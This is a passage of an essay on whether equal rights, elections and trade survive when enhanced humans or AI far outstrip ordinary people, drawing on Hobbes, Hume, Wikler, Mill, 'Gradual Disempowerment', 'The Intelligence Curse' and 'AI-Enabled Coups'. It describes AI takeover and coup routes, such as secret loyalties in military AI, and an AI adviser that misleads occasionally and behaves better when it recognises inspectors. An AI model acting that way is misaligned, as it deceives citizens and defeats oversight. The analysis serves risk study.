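In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are naturally equal because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought that minds were even more equal than bodies. He regarded practical wisdom as a product of experience, which people gain equally if they spend equal time on the same things.

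Technology could change both of these facts. Intelligence, as defined here, is partly the ability to learn more from the same experience, so enhancement would directly remove Hobbes's equality of minds. Equality of bodies would last longer, because an enhanced person would still need sleep and could still be poisoned. An AI system with copies in many data centres would be much harder to destroy.

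Hobbes also argued that people must acknowledge each other as equals even if nature made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument treats equal rights as the terms of a peace settlement. It gives the strong a reason to respect the rights of anyone who could cause them serious trouble, but no reason to include people who could not.

### Hume's powerless creatures

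In *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered people who could cause no trouble. He argued that the rules of justice, by which he mostly meant property rules, get all their authority from being useful. Nobody owns the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and a shipwrecked sailor may take anything that floats, whoever owns it.

Hume then imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He concluded that humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures would have no rights or property. Notes for a class at Pomona College quote him as writing, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

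Ordinary people might be in the position of Hume's creatures next to vastly more capable people. *Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) points out that these creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status, but can't do anything about it.

Readers disagree about whether Hume was saying who deserves justice or only explaining when people will establish it. Baier considers the explanatory reading the most charitable. On this reading, conventions that serve the strong might also protect the weak, just as laws made by adults alone give children rights, but the weak can't count on it. Hume's wording supports this reading more than it seems to. He wrote that humans "should not" be restrained by justice in dealing with the creatures, but in eighteenth-century English this often meant "would not". He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted"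 them to throw off all restraints of justice, which sounds like a criticism.

But the explanatory reading does not solve the problem, because Hume thought that usefulness was the only source of the *obligation* to be just. If rules protecting the creatures would be useless, nobody has a duty of justice to follow them. Yet a rule against taking the creatures' possessions would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume could call it useless only by counting the benefits to humans alone, which assumes that the creatures' interests don't matter.

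Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, interprets Hume in a way that might avoid this assumption. On Cruise's account, conventions create obligations of justice if they solve important shared problems in a way that people would approve of from what Hume called the general point of view, roughly that of someone who sets aside their own position. A convention that left one group at another's mercy might fail this test. Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum have objected that Hume cannot explain what is wrong with oppression, but Cruise thinks they underestimate what the theory can explain. If Cruise is right, a follower of Hume could condemn enhanced people who took everything from the rest, though condemnation alone would not stop them.

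The only practical protection Hume gave the creatures was human kindness. Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that kindness is not enough. Hume believed people can feel for anyone whose suffering they notice, but they mostly act for those close to them, and not always even then. A right also lets people demand what they could only hope for if they depended on kindness.

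In a 1752 essay, which the Pomona College notes also quote, Hume observed that masters who had held great authority over others since infancy commonly showed little humanity. The treatment of animals is similar evidence of how badly people can treat those in their power. Many countries have laws against animal cruelty and many people adore their pets, but humans kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food.

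The first genetically enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, so the human tendency to favour family would protect some unenhanced people. This protection might not last. Douglas (2015) mentions in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* that enhanced people could become so different from everyone else that they would no longer empathise with them. AI systems would have no human relatives, so any concern they had for people would have to come from their training.

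### Wikler's argument for guardianship

The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that concern for less capable people could itself be a reason to take away their rights. He did so in a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement*, which Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise and Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes at length. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

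1. Society may restrict the liberties of people who cannot manage their own affairs, in order to protect them from serious harm.
2. Whether people can manage their affairs depends partly on how demanding their surroundings are.
3. The majority may arrange those surroundings to suit itself, even if this leaves some people unable to manage.
4. A cognitively enhanced majority might arrange them in a way that today's normal adults could not manage.
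5. Therefore an enhanced majority could be justified in restricting the liberties of unenhanced people for their own good.

Wikler describes a person with a mild intellectual disability who manages well on some farms but becomes incompetent on moving to a city, because more capable people have arranged the city to suit themselves. He denies that everyone has a natural right to self-determination that would rule out every environment that disadvantages less talented people. He asks whether enhanced people could be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, and answers, "In a word: yes". Bostrom and Savulescu describe his answer as a tentative yes that applies only under certain circumstances.

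Wikler's argument supports fewer restrictions than it seems to, because he says that humane guardians try to leave people as much free choice as they safely can. It might justify stopping people from signing contracts they could not understand. It is a much weaker argument for taking away their vote, because a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters rarely hurt themselves by voting foolishly. Someone who wanted to disenfranchise the unenhanced would have to argue that their votes harmed other people, which is not a paternalistic argument.

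The third premise is the easiest to dispute. If a city builds a road that some residents can't cross safely, it should build them a crossing before it considers keeping them indoors. Wikler's claim that people have no right to block *every* arrangement that disadvantages them is compatible with a duty to make up for the disadvantage. An enhanced majority might owe everyone else simple versions of essential services, or help in using the complicated ones. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) already requires governments to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. A more capable majority would probably find such support easier to provide.

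People can also be competent without being able to cope alone. Few adults could perform surgery or draft a pension contract, but they can hire someone who can. A patient needs to understand the main risks of an operation, which a good surgeon can explain without teaching the patient medicine. Relying on experts stops working if nobody can explain the choice in terms the person understands, or if the person can't tell honest advisers from dishonest ones. The second problem already exists. In the experiments with elite debaters, people could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

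Douglas describes another way ordinary people could lose their place in politics. Most people think adults are entitled to run democratic institutions that legally exclude children and that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might likewise be entitled to replace present institutions with their own, even if ordinary people could no longer take part effectively. They could do this without appointing themselves anyone's guardians. Douglas regards this exclusion as a possible harm of enhancement, but not obviously a decisive reason against it, because the unenhanced could benefit from lower prices and faster scientific progress.

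### A threshold of competence

One reply to Wikler is that equal rights require only a certain level of ability, the competence threshold. Present adults would still be above it, however capable other people became. The philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre.

Wikler contrasts the threshold view with a relativistic one, on which competence depends on how a person compares with others. Psychologists usually treat an IQ of about 70, two standard deviations below the mean, as one sign of intellectual disability. To see how much the choice between the two views matters, suppose that a society always set its cutoff for competence two standard deviations below its current mean IQ, and that enhancement raised some people's IQ by 50 points on today's scale.

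| Share of population enhanced | Cut-off on today's IQ scale | Share of unenhanced people below it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 2% |
| 50% | 67 | 1% |
| 80% | 90 | 25% |
| 90% | 103 | 57% |
| 99% | 118 | 88% |

With a fixed threshold of 70, the share of unenhanced people below the line would stay at 2% however many others were enhanced. Even under the relative standard, the unenhanced would be no worse off until the enhanced were a large majority, because scores in an evenly split population vary so much that the cut-off falls slightly. So a small enhanced elite could not use the relative standard to declare most people incompetent.

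Actual laws on competence judge people at least partly by an absolute standard. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults decide for themselves if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. They do not lose this right by choosing unwisely, and other people's intelligence makes no difference. But a person may pass the test for a simple decision and fail it for a complicated one. If most important decisions became more complicated, many adults would fail more often even if their abilities stayed the same.

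A fixed threshold therefore answers the relativistic view but not Wikler's point about surroundings. To protect the unenhanced, it must be combined with a duty to keep important decisions understandable, or be based on abilities that depend less on surroundings. Rawls chose the capacities for a conception of a good life and for a sense of justice, neither of which a person would lose by moving from a farm to a city.

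The threshold may also seem suspicious because it is just low enough for most people to pass. If losing ability can take away someone's independence, it is not obvious why gaining ability should never bring extra authority. Defenders of the threshold can reply that anyone who can understand reasons and make plans is already able to run their own life, and doesn't lose the right to do so when someone more able comes along.

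The comparison with driving also shows a weakness of thresholds. If automated cars became a hundred times safer than human drivers, many people would want to ban humans from driving on public roads, because bad drivers kill other people. When mistakes endanger others, the ability society requires may reasonably depend on the alternatives.

### The liberal defence of the unenhanced

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability. If this is right, one can reject Wikler's conclusion and still accept guardianship for, say, people with severe dementia. But this position requires a reason why greater competence does not bring authority over people who are already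 competent.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a classic of this tradition, contains two possible reasons. Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A sufficiently accurate model of a person could make this false, but present models are nowhere near good enough. The digital twins in the simulation experiments barely predicted how individuals would differ in new situations. Mill also thought that living in one's own way has value even if another way would be better. This reason would hold even with a perfect model, because it doesn't depend on who knows best.

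However, Mill's exceptions show how a threshold for liberty can serve the people who apply it. He excluded children from his principle, and also entire societies that he considered too backward to improve through free discussion. He defended despotism over those societies if its purpose was to improve them. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The British decided who fell below Mill's threshold, and they benefited from the decision. Enhanced people would have the same conflict of interest in judging the unenhanced, who might be unable to follow their reasoning well enough to dispute it.

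Guardianship over children is also temporary, because children grow up, judge how their parents treated them and take charge of their own lives. Unenhanced adults could judge their guardians in this way only if they accepted enhancement themselves. If enhancement were safe and cheap, offering it to them would respect them more than taking over their decisions. But a government might make a productive enhancement compulsory. Douglas notes that the belief that primary education raises productivity helped to make schooling compulsory.

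Hanson uses Wikler's case to test paternalists, asking whether people who believe their superior minds justify ruling others' lives would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds. Paternalists who want to protect only people below a threshold of competence can consistently refuse, but those who want to overrule other competent adults because they know better have a harder time explaining why the enhanced should not overrule them too.

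### Whether enhancement would make better citizens

Enhanced people might not want to rule anyone. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that some biomedical enhancements could strengthen the qualities that make people good citizens, such as solidarity with fellow citizens and a willingness to debate with opponents instead of coercing or manipulating them. Education already does some of this by preparing people to take part in politics. As evidence that modern democracies need help, Jefferson and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Putnam, who reported in 1995 that participation in American churches, unions and other organisations had fallen since the 1960s, in many cases by up to half.

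The argument depends on changing people's attitudes as well as their intelligence. Jefferson and colleagues concede that worries about social solidarity would be justified if enhancement were only cognitive. They also discuss the danger that unequal access could produce an elite that used great political skill to serve itself.

Experiments on intelligence and cooperation do little to reduce this worry. Students with high reasoning scores learned to cooperate more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in that game either player can punish the other for cheating. Hume would have expected cooperation there, since each side can make the other feel its resentment. We cannot infer from these results how very intelligent people would treat those who could not retaliate.

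Kindness would therefore probably need its own enhancement, and the people paying might choose a different one. Douglas gives the example of a ruthless businessman who suppresses his altruistic feelings to become more efficient. A government breeding soldiers or advisers might also care more about loyalty than tolerance.

### Whether enhanced beings would matter more

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement could undermine equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he based equal dignity on an essence that all humans share, which he called "factor X". According to Bostrom and Savulescu, he believed that liberal democracy depends on this essence and that enhancement might alter it unintentionally. They also note that he left it undefined, so it is hard to know what would alter it. People already differ widely in intelligence without losing their claim to equal dignity.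 If factor X involves intelligence at all, it presumably requires only a minimum level, and making people more intelligent would not take them below it.

Other philosophers have asked whether enhanced beings could have a higher *moral status*, meaning that they would matter more for their own sake. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to provide organs for five others, but acceptable to kill a pig for its heart valves. If humans are protected in this way because of their mental abilities, beings with far greater abilities might have even stronger protection. It might then be acceptable to sacrifice an ordinary human to save several enhanced beings.

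One can resist this conclusion by treating moral status as another threshold. If a being has full status because it can understand reasons and answer for its actions, then being better at these things makes it more admirable but does not raise its status. Supporters of a higher status reply that rocks, animals and people already form a series of levels, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were at the top. People's wish to remain there isn't evidence either way, but three levels are weak evidence of a fourth, particularly if nobody can describe the ability that would define it.

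McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses a difficulty for any view that ties status closely to mental ability. Some people are born with cognitive capacities no greater than those of higher animals, yet most of us believe their status is much higher. If we are right, status does not simply fall with ability, and there is less reason to expect it to rise with ability. McMahan thinks the possibility of enhancement makes some of the inconsistencies in our beliefs about status worse but may also help explain why people have special protection.

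Equal status would not guarantee equal treatment, because a being with the same status as us could still have stronger claims. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, an enhanced person with 500 years left to live or an ordinary person with 40. Even if the hospital gives their interests equal weight, it might save the enhanced patient because that patient has more to lose.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that enhancement could create beings with a higher moral status and that creating them would be wrong. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the first claim but rejects the second. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) suggests that ordinary people might lose some of their immunity to being permissibly harmed without the overall distribution of immunity becoming any worse.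 The people who lost it might still reasonably object.

Higher moral status would not by itself give a being the right to rule others. A being whose life mattered more than ours might have no right to run our lives if we could run them ourselves. Authority does not require higher status either, since parents have authority over children whose lives matter as much as their own. People could therefore agree about moral status and still disagree about Wikler's argument about competence.

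People can have equal moral status without others respecting it. Enslaved people had the same moral status as their owners, but many owners found it profitable to believe otherwise. Much more capable beings might deceive themselves about ordinary people in the same way, and a sound argument for equal rights would help only if somebody had the power to make them heed it.

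## Whether elections would still restrain the more capable

Elections give rulers a reason to heed people they might prefer to ignore. They also combine what millions of voters know, and they let rivals settle who governs without fighting. Some of these functions work even if voters are far less capable than the people they elect, but others depend on voters being strong enough to cause trouble.

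### Pooling what voters know

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes people choosing between two options by majority vote. The voters are competent, meaning each has the same better-than-even chance of picking the better option, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100%. If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, it falls towards zero.

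| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

When voters do barely better than chance, someone who could make each of them two percentage points less accurate would therefore turn a majority that is usually right into one that is usually wrong, and a larger electorate would make the wrong result more likely. Conversations with AI changed far more minds than that in the persuasion experiments, though most of the effect faded and nobody argued the other side. But if each of 1,001 voters is right 60% of the time, losing two points makes almost no difference, because the majority is still nearly certain to be right.

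The independence condition is a more serious weakness. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it conflicts with the competence condition, and they doubt the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. People usually become competent by reading and listening, often using the same sources as everyone else. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence. Adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading.

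An AI system that many voters consult would be a shared source of this kind. Suppose that 500 out of 10,001 voters follow the same AI adviser, while the rest decide independently and are right 51% of the time. The majority is almost always right when the adviser is right, but less than 0.1% of the time when the adviser is wrong. The electorate is therefore right about as often as the adviser, although only one voter in twenty uses it.

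Majority voting can pool people's judgments well even when voters differ in ability. The majority verdict of about 4,100 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time, and adding the expert to the group does not make it less reliable. But the more reliable the expert, the less the other voters add. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions even for a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space, but concedes that this argument for democracy may become less compelling. The concession does little to weaken its case, because many elections are partly about what people want, such as how much to spend on pensions and how much on schools, and those questions often have no correct answer for an expert to know.

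### Removing bad governments

Voters can get rid of a bad government without knowing which policies would have been better. As Goldstein and Salib point out, voters only have to notice that things are going badly. Elections could therefore still remove bad governments even if rulers became vastly more capable than voters.

Voters do have to notice bad government, though. If they have an 80% chance of removing a bad government at each election, getting rid of it takes an average of 1.25 elections, or five years with an election every four years. If the government manages their perceptions well enough to cut that chance to 20%, it takes an average of five elections, or 20 years. People can see for themselves that food has become expensive or that they have waited months for an operation, but not whether their government has handed control of its weapons to a system that nobody in the ministry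 understands. The next election may come too late to reverse that decision.

For elections to restrain the more capable, changing the government must also change what it does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagine politicians who increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If rival parties all relied on the same system, newly elected politicians could still get the same advice as those they replaced.

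A defeated government also has to leave. The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy on the grounds that it lets people get rid of governments without bloodshed. *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, starts from this defence and argues that even choosing governments by coin toss could keep the peace, because the losers may win later. Suppose a party has just lost a toss and expects to win half of the next ten. If it accepts the result, it can expect five terms in office. If it fights and has a 40% chance of ruling for all ten terms, it can expect only four, and the war would destroy much of what it hoped to govern. But a party with a 95% chance of winning the fight could expect nine and a half terms, and would have much less reason to accept the result.

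Przeworski also argues that counting votes has an advantage over tossing a coin. If people are about equally strong, both sides can judge from the count roughly who would win a fight, so the smaller side has a reason not to start one. The count is a worse guide when fighting depends more on technology than on numbers. A party with 20% of the votes and all the autonomous weapons would know that its opponents were weaker than the result suggested. For elections to restrain people in this way, the people must be roughly equal in strength, though not in intelligence.

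### The threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a 2006 model, which Goldstein and Salib summarise, to explain why a rich elite might give poor people the vote. The poor can revolt, but their chance of success varies. When it is high, the elite is willing to pay them not to revolt, but nobody believes it will keep paying once the danger has passed.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an elite has an income of 100 units a year, and the poor can overthrow it only in a crisis, which happens in one year out of ten. A successful revolt would bring the poor 40 units a year, or 800 over 20 years, because the fighting would destroy the rest of the income. The elite can offer the poor its entire income during a crisis, but the poor expect nothing between crises. They therefore expect 100 now and about 190 over the following 19 years, a total of 290, so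 they revolt.

Extending the vote is a harder promise for the elite to break, because the majority then sets the taxes. If voters take 45 units a year, they receive 900 over the 20 years, which is better for them than a revolt. The elite keeps 55 a year instead of losing everything.

In this model, the elite shares power when the threat of revolt is serious but temporary. If crises were more frequent, the elite could prevent a revolt without elections. With a crisis every other year, the poor could expect up to 1,050 units from payments made during crises alone.

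The elite would have no reason to give poor people the vote if the threat disappeared permanently beforehand, and might take the vote back if the threat disappeared afterwards. In the example, democracy costs the elite 45 units a year, so a coup that cost 200 units would pay for itself in less than five years. A coup is usually riskier than in this example because soldiers and officials may refuse to take part and the public may resist.

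Goldstein and Salib doubt that the chance of revolution will fall to zero. New technology may help governments detect plots, but it may also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, which would give leaders more to fear. But this threat would be a poor substitute for the one in the model, because someone who can release a deadly disease cannot promise that everyone else will refrain if the government raises benefits. A frightened government might spend the money on surveillance instead.

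They also suggest that leaders who relied on AI agents to suppress revolt might have to bargain with those agents. The agents could have their own goals, and if they owned very little, they might want redistribution too. That is possible, but the leaders would then be conceding to AI, and ordinary people would benefit only if the agents needed human allies or demanded terms that covered everybody.

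Besides fear of revolt, governments have other reasons to extend or protect the right to vote, which the model leaves out. New Zealand, for example, gave women the vote in 1893 although nobody feared an armed uprising by women. But people who rely on the conscience of those in power are in much the same position as Hume's powerless creatures.

### States that need fewer citizens

Governments also depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army, run the offices and mostly obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments serving human interests, and that people underestimate it because no state has ever been without it. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate people and give them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think, for example, that autocratic governments' investment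 in education was a substantial factor in South Korea and Taiwan's move to democracy about two generations later.

If AI systems did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and replaced most police officers and soldiers, much of this dependence would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call the result *gradual disempowerment*, which doesn't require any AI to seize power. States automate because their rivals do, and each step may bring real benefits, such as less crime or more efficient services. People would keep voting, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

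*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. States that can live on oil or minerals tend to neglect their people and have worse institutions, a pattern known as the "resource curse". In *I've held this view for years*, part of a LessWrong discussion of the idea, a defender of the comparison argues that AI need not literally behave like a natural resource as long as it creates similar incentives. The defender expects powerful organisations to build AI that does what they ask, regardless of the effect on everyone else.

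Drago and Laine also borrow an older example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had them, and this elite dominated the battlefield. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population. Armies of foot soldiers replaced the elite, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

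Nobody had to become more intelligent for either change to happen. Cheap AI would not necessarily spread power as cheap iron did. A king who wanted a large army with iron weapons needed many willing men to carry them, whereas one person can own a million drones that fly themselves. Cheap AI would therefore help citizens only if they also owned and controlled it. Even iron did not bring most people political rights. Assyria, for example, had large armies with iron weapons and a king with enormous power.

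The evidence for a political resource curse is also disputed. Most published research claims to find one, but some credible studies find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* blames the curse on competition for easy income and the use of that income to buy political support, and argues that institutions that enforce impartial treatment can limit the damage. Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse, and Congo of one that did not. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* replies that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

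The curse may also take away people's influence without making them poor. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live fairly comfortably but have little say in who governs them, and a state that lived on AI profits might treat its people the same way. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, wrongly groups these two countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. It recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want.

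Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states fails. The theory that the pessimists cite applies to states whose income comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. The typical example is a Gulf state that owns its oil and does not need taxes. But a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

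This dependence gives ordinary citizens influence only if they own some of the AI. Suppose that five equally large AI companies pay 80% of a country's taxes. If one of them stopped paying, the government would lose 16% of its revenue, almost as much as the 20% it would lose if everyone else stopped. Goldstein and Salib answer that taxation partly determines who owns AI, because people who receive generous payments from the state can buy shares in AI companies.

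They also use *selectorate theory* to argue that concentrated ownership might matter less than it seems. In this theory, leaders spend public money to satisfy whoever keeps them in office. A dictator with $1 billion and 1,000 essential supporters can give each of them $1 million. A prime minister with the same budget who needs ten million votes could give each supporter only $100, so schools and roads that everybody can use are a cheaper way to win. If one company owned all the AI, most voters would gain from taxing it heavily or confiscating it, and a politician who promised to do so would be popular.

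This answer assumes that votes still decide who governs, which the pessimists doubt. A parliament could pass a law confiscating the company's AI, but if the tax office, police and army all ran on that AI, it is unclear who would enforce the law. The answer is stronger for the years before the state depends on the AI in this way, because a company that still needs courts, electricity and human staff is much easier to tax or break up than one that supplies the government's own security.

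Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, for example, they may all withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Workers who expect AI to make them powerless might similarly strike or protest while they still have some influence. Jedlička calls a social upheaval that comes before the technology a *social singularity*.

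Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Both sides could be right about different countries. Early resistance might produce strong protections in one country, while unrest in another might persuade the government to automate its police sooner.

### Coups that need few people

People trying to seize power illegally have needed a lot of help. In August 1991, Soviet opponents of reform tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for such help.

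"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Developers could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 people has a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one with ten has a 90% chance.

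The plotters' power would come from controlling capable systems that never refused an order, so they would not have to be more intelligent than anyone else. Two people of equal ability could have hugely unequal power. Genetic enhancement is less dangerous in this respect because an enhanced soldier can still refuse an order, unless a government has bred soldiers for obedience.

To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend AI that refuses to help anyone take power illegally, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to the most capable systems. These protections have to be in place before the army depends on AI, because afterwards the people who control the systems could keep inspectors out.

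### AI voters

Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy would need new rules if AI systems became citizens. A company could produce AI voters cheaply and choose their preferences, whereas raising a child takes many years and parents have little control over the child's detailed political opinions. If each AI had a vote, AI systems could soon outnumber humans, and whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy the election. Genetic enhancement does not create this problem, because each enhanced person has only one vote and grows up no faster than anyone else.

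Several rules have been proposed for voting by AI systems. An AI designed to serve a particular person could have no vote, since its vote would only duplicate that person's. AI systems with preferences of their own could share a fixed fraction of the total vote. The law could also limit how fast AI systems reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new ones.

Limiting AI systems to a fixed fraction of the vote would not by itself stop them from deciding elections. If they had 10% of the vote and all voted the same way, they could decide any election in which the human vote was closer than about 56 to 44. Random variation among the systems would break up the bloc, but votes that differ at random tend to cancel out, so there would be little point in granting them. Goldstein and Salib say that the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have a wellbeing that matters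 morally.

They would put many of these rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them. In their view, everyone should prefer such rules if manipulating the vote takes substantial resources, has an uncertain outcome and might destroy the shared benefits of democracy. A group sure of winning would have much less reason to agree, so it would be safer to adopt the rules before any group was that far ahead.

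### An AI adviser for every citizen

If voters cannot keep up with much more capable governments and companies, one solution is to give voters capable AI of their own. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the Free Systems project, proposes an AI delegate for each citizen. It could follow council meetings, check what elected representatives do between elections, claim benefits and suggest how to vote. The essay cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about the candidates and relied less on party labels, and their representatives worked harder.

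Drago and Laine support similar tools, including "digital advocates", which would convey people's wishes to policymakers. *The Intelligence Curse* also suggests that language models could serve as advisers that opposing sides trust, because a model has no personal agenda. But Drago and Laine do not expect better institutions to be enough by themselves. They also want ordinary people to remain economically useful for as long as possible, so that governments and companies keep needing them.

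Experiments by the Free Systems project suggest that an AI adviser can mislead a voter even if nobody intends it to. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read much of the party's website but little from established newspapers or other parties. AI recommendations on how shareholders should vote closely matched those of professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed them. Agents were also more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist when researchers gave them repetitive, grinding work.

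The companies that build the models also control them, so a citizen who asked an AI delegate to file a complaint against its maker would have no guarantee that the delegate would argue the case properly. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes a duty of loyalty to the user, like a trustee's, and technical safeguards that would make violations detectable, though neither existed when the essay appeared.

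Most people could not check their adviser's reasoning. Patients can't check a surgeon's work either, but they usually find out whether they have recovered. Political advice is harder to judge by results, because a voter never finds out what would have happened if the other candidate had won.

A dishonest adviser could also tell the truth nearly all the time. If it misled people on one question in a hundred, a citizen who checked 20 of its answers at random would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. An independent organisation that checked 500 answers would miss the problem less than 1% of the time, and could warn everyone. Citizens don't have to check the adviser themselves if somebody they trust can. This works only if the answers can be checked and the adviser can't recognise the inspectors and behave better for them.

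Using several advisers from competing companies would also help. If three advisers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if they all learned from the same texts and make the same mistakes, asking three is no better than asking one.

Even excellent advisers would close only the gap in knowledge. They could tell citizens that their government was hiding its failures and help them agree on whom to elect instead. Whether the defeated government then left office would still depend on who controlled the army.

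## Whether trade stays fair when one side is far more capable

Markets seem to need less equality than elections do. People already buy phones and insurance from companies that know far more about these products than they do, and they usually gain from it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used the principle now called comparative advantage to explain why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle is a strong reply to the fourth premise as applied to markets, but it holds only under conditions that a large gap in ability could remove.

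### Trade between unequal producers

Suppose a strong party can produce 100 units of research or 100 units of food in a day, while a weak party can produce one unit of research or four units of food. Either can also divide its day between the two. The strong party is 100 times as good at research and 25 times as good at farming, but it gives up a whole unit of research for each unit of food it produces, while the weak party gives up only a quarter of a unit. Both therefore gain if they trade at any rate between a quarter of a unit and one unit of research per unit of food. The table shows what each ends up with if the rate is half a unit and each would otherwise spend half the day on each task.

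| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party | 50 research, 50 food | 51 research, 50 food |
| Weak party | 0.5 research, 2 food | 1 research, 2 food |

The weak party farms all day and trades two of its four units of food for one unit of research. The strong party now needs to grow only 48 units of food, so it produces 52 units of research and gives one to the weak party.

Trade doubles the weak party's supply of research but raises the strong party's total output by only 1%. If the strong party became ten times as productive at both tasks, the two could still trade on the same terms, but the strong party's gain would shrink to 0.1% of its output. The strong party would stop trading if explaining what it wanted, or checking the quality of the food, reduced its output by more than one unit a day.

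Goldstein and Salib expect trade to continue even between civilisations with very different technology, but they accept that if the gap in intelligence between humans and AI becomes too large, the cost of communication may stop anyone from hiring humans. They add that this would give both humans and AI a financial reason to enhance human abilities.

### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

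A party can gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. The weak party can get at most four units of food a day, however it spends its time, so if it needs five, trade will not keep it alive.

Goldstein and Salib think human wages could rise as AI improves. As long as AI can't do all the valuable work available, a person who takes over a routine task frees some AI for more valuable work, and an employer will pay the person up to the value of that work. But wages could fall if the valuable work ran out, or if AI needed the same scarce resources that people need to live.

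Land is one such resource. Suppose the weak party rents the field where it grows its four units of food, and the strong party could grow ten units there. The landlord can charge the strong party more rent than the weak party could pay. If the weak party owns the field, however, it can rent it out for up to ten units of food and eat better than it did by farming. Once AI competes for scarce resources, people's living standards may depend more on what they own than on their abilities.

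Goldstein and Salib rely on taxation to spread ownership and income. They cite two economic theorems which show that, under certain assumptions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and a government can reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets operate. An outcome in which one party owns almost everything can be efficient in this sense, so the theorems do not guarantee fairness without redistribution. If voters could still make governments redistribute wealth, ordinary people would remain the main customers, and companies would keep producing what those people wanted.

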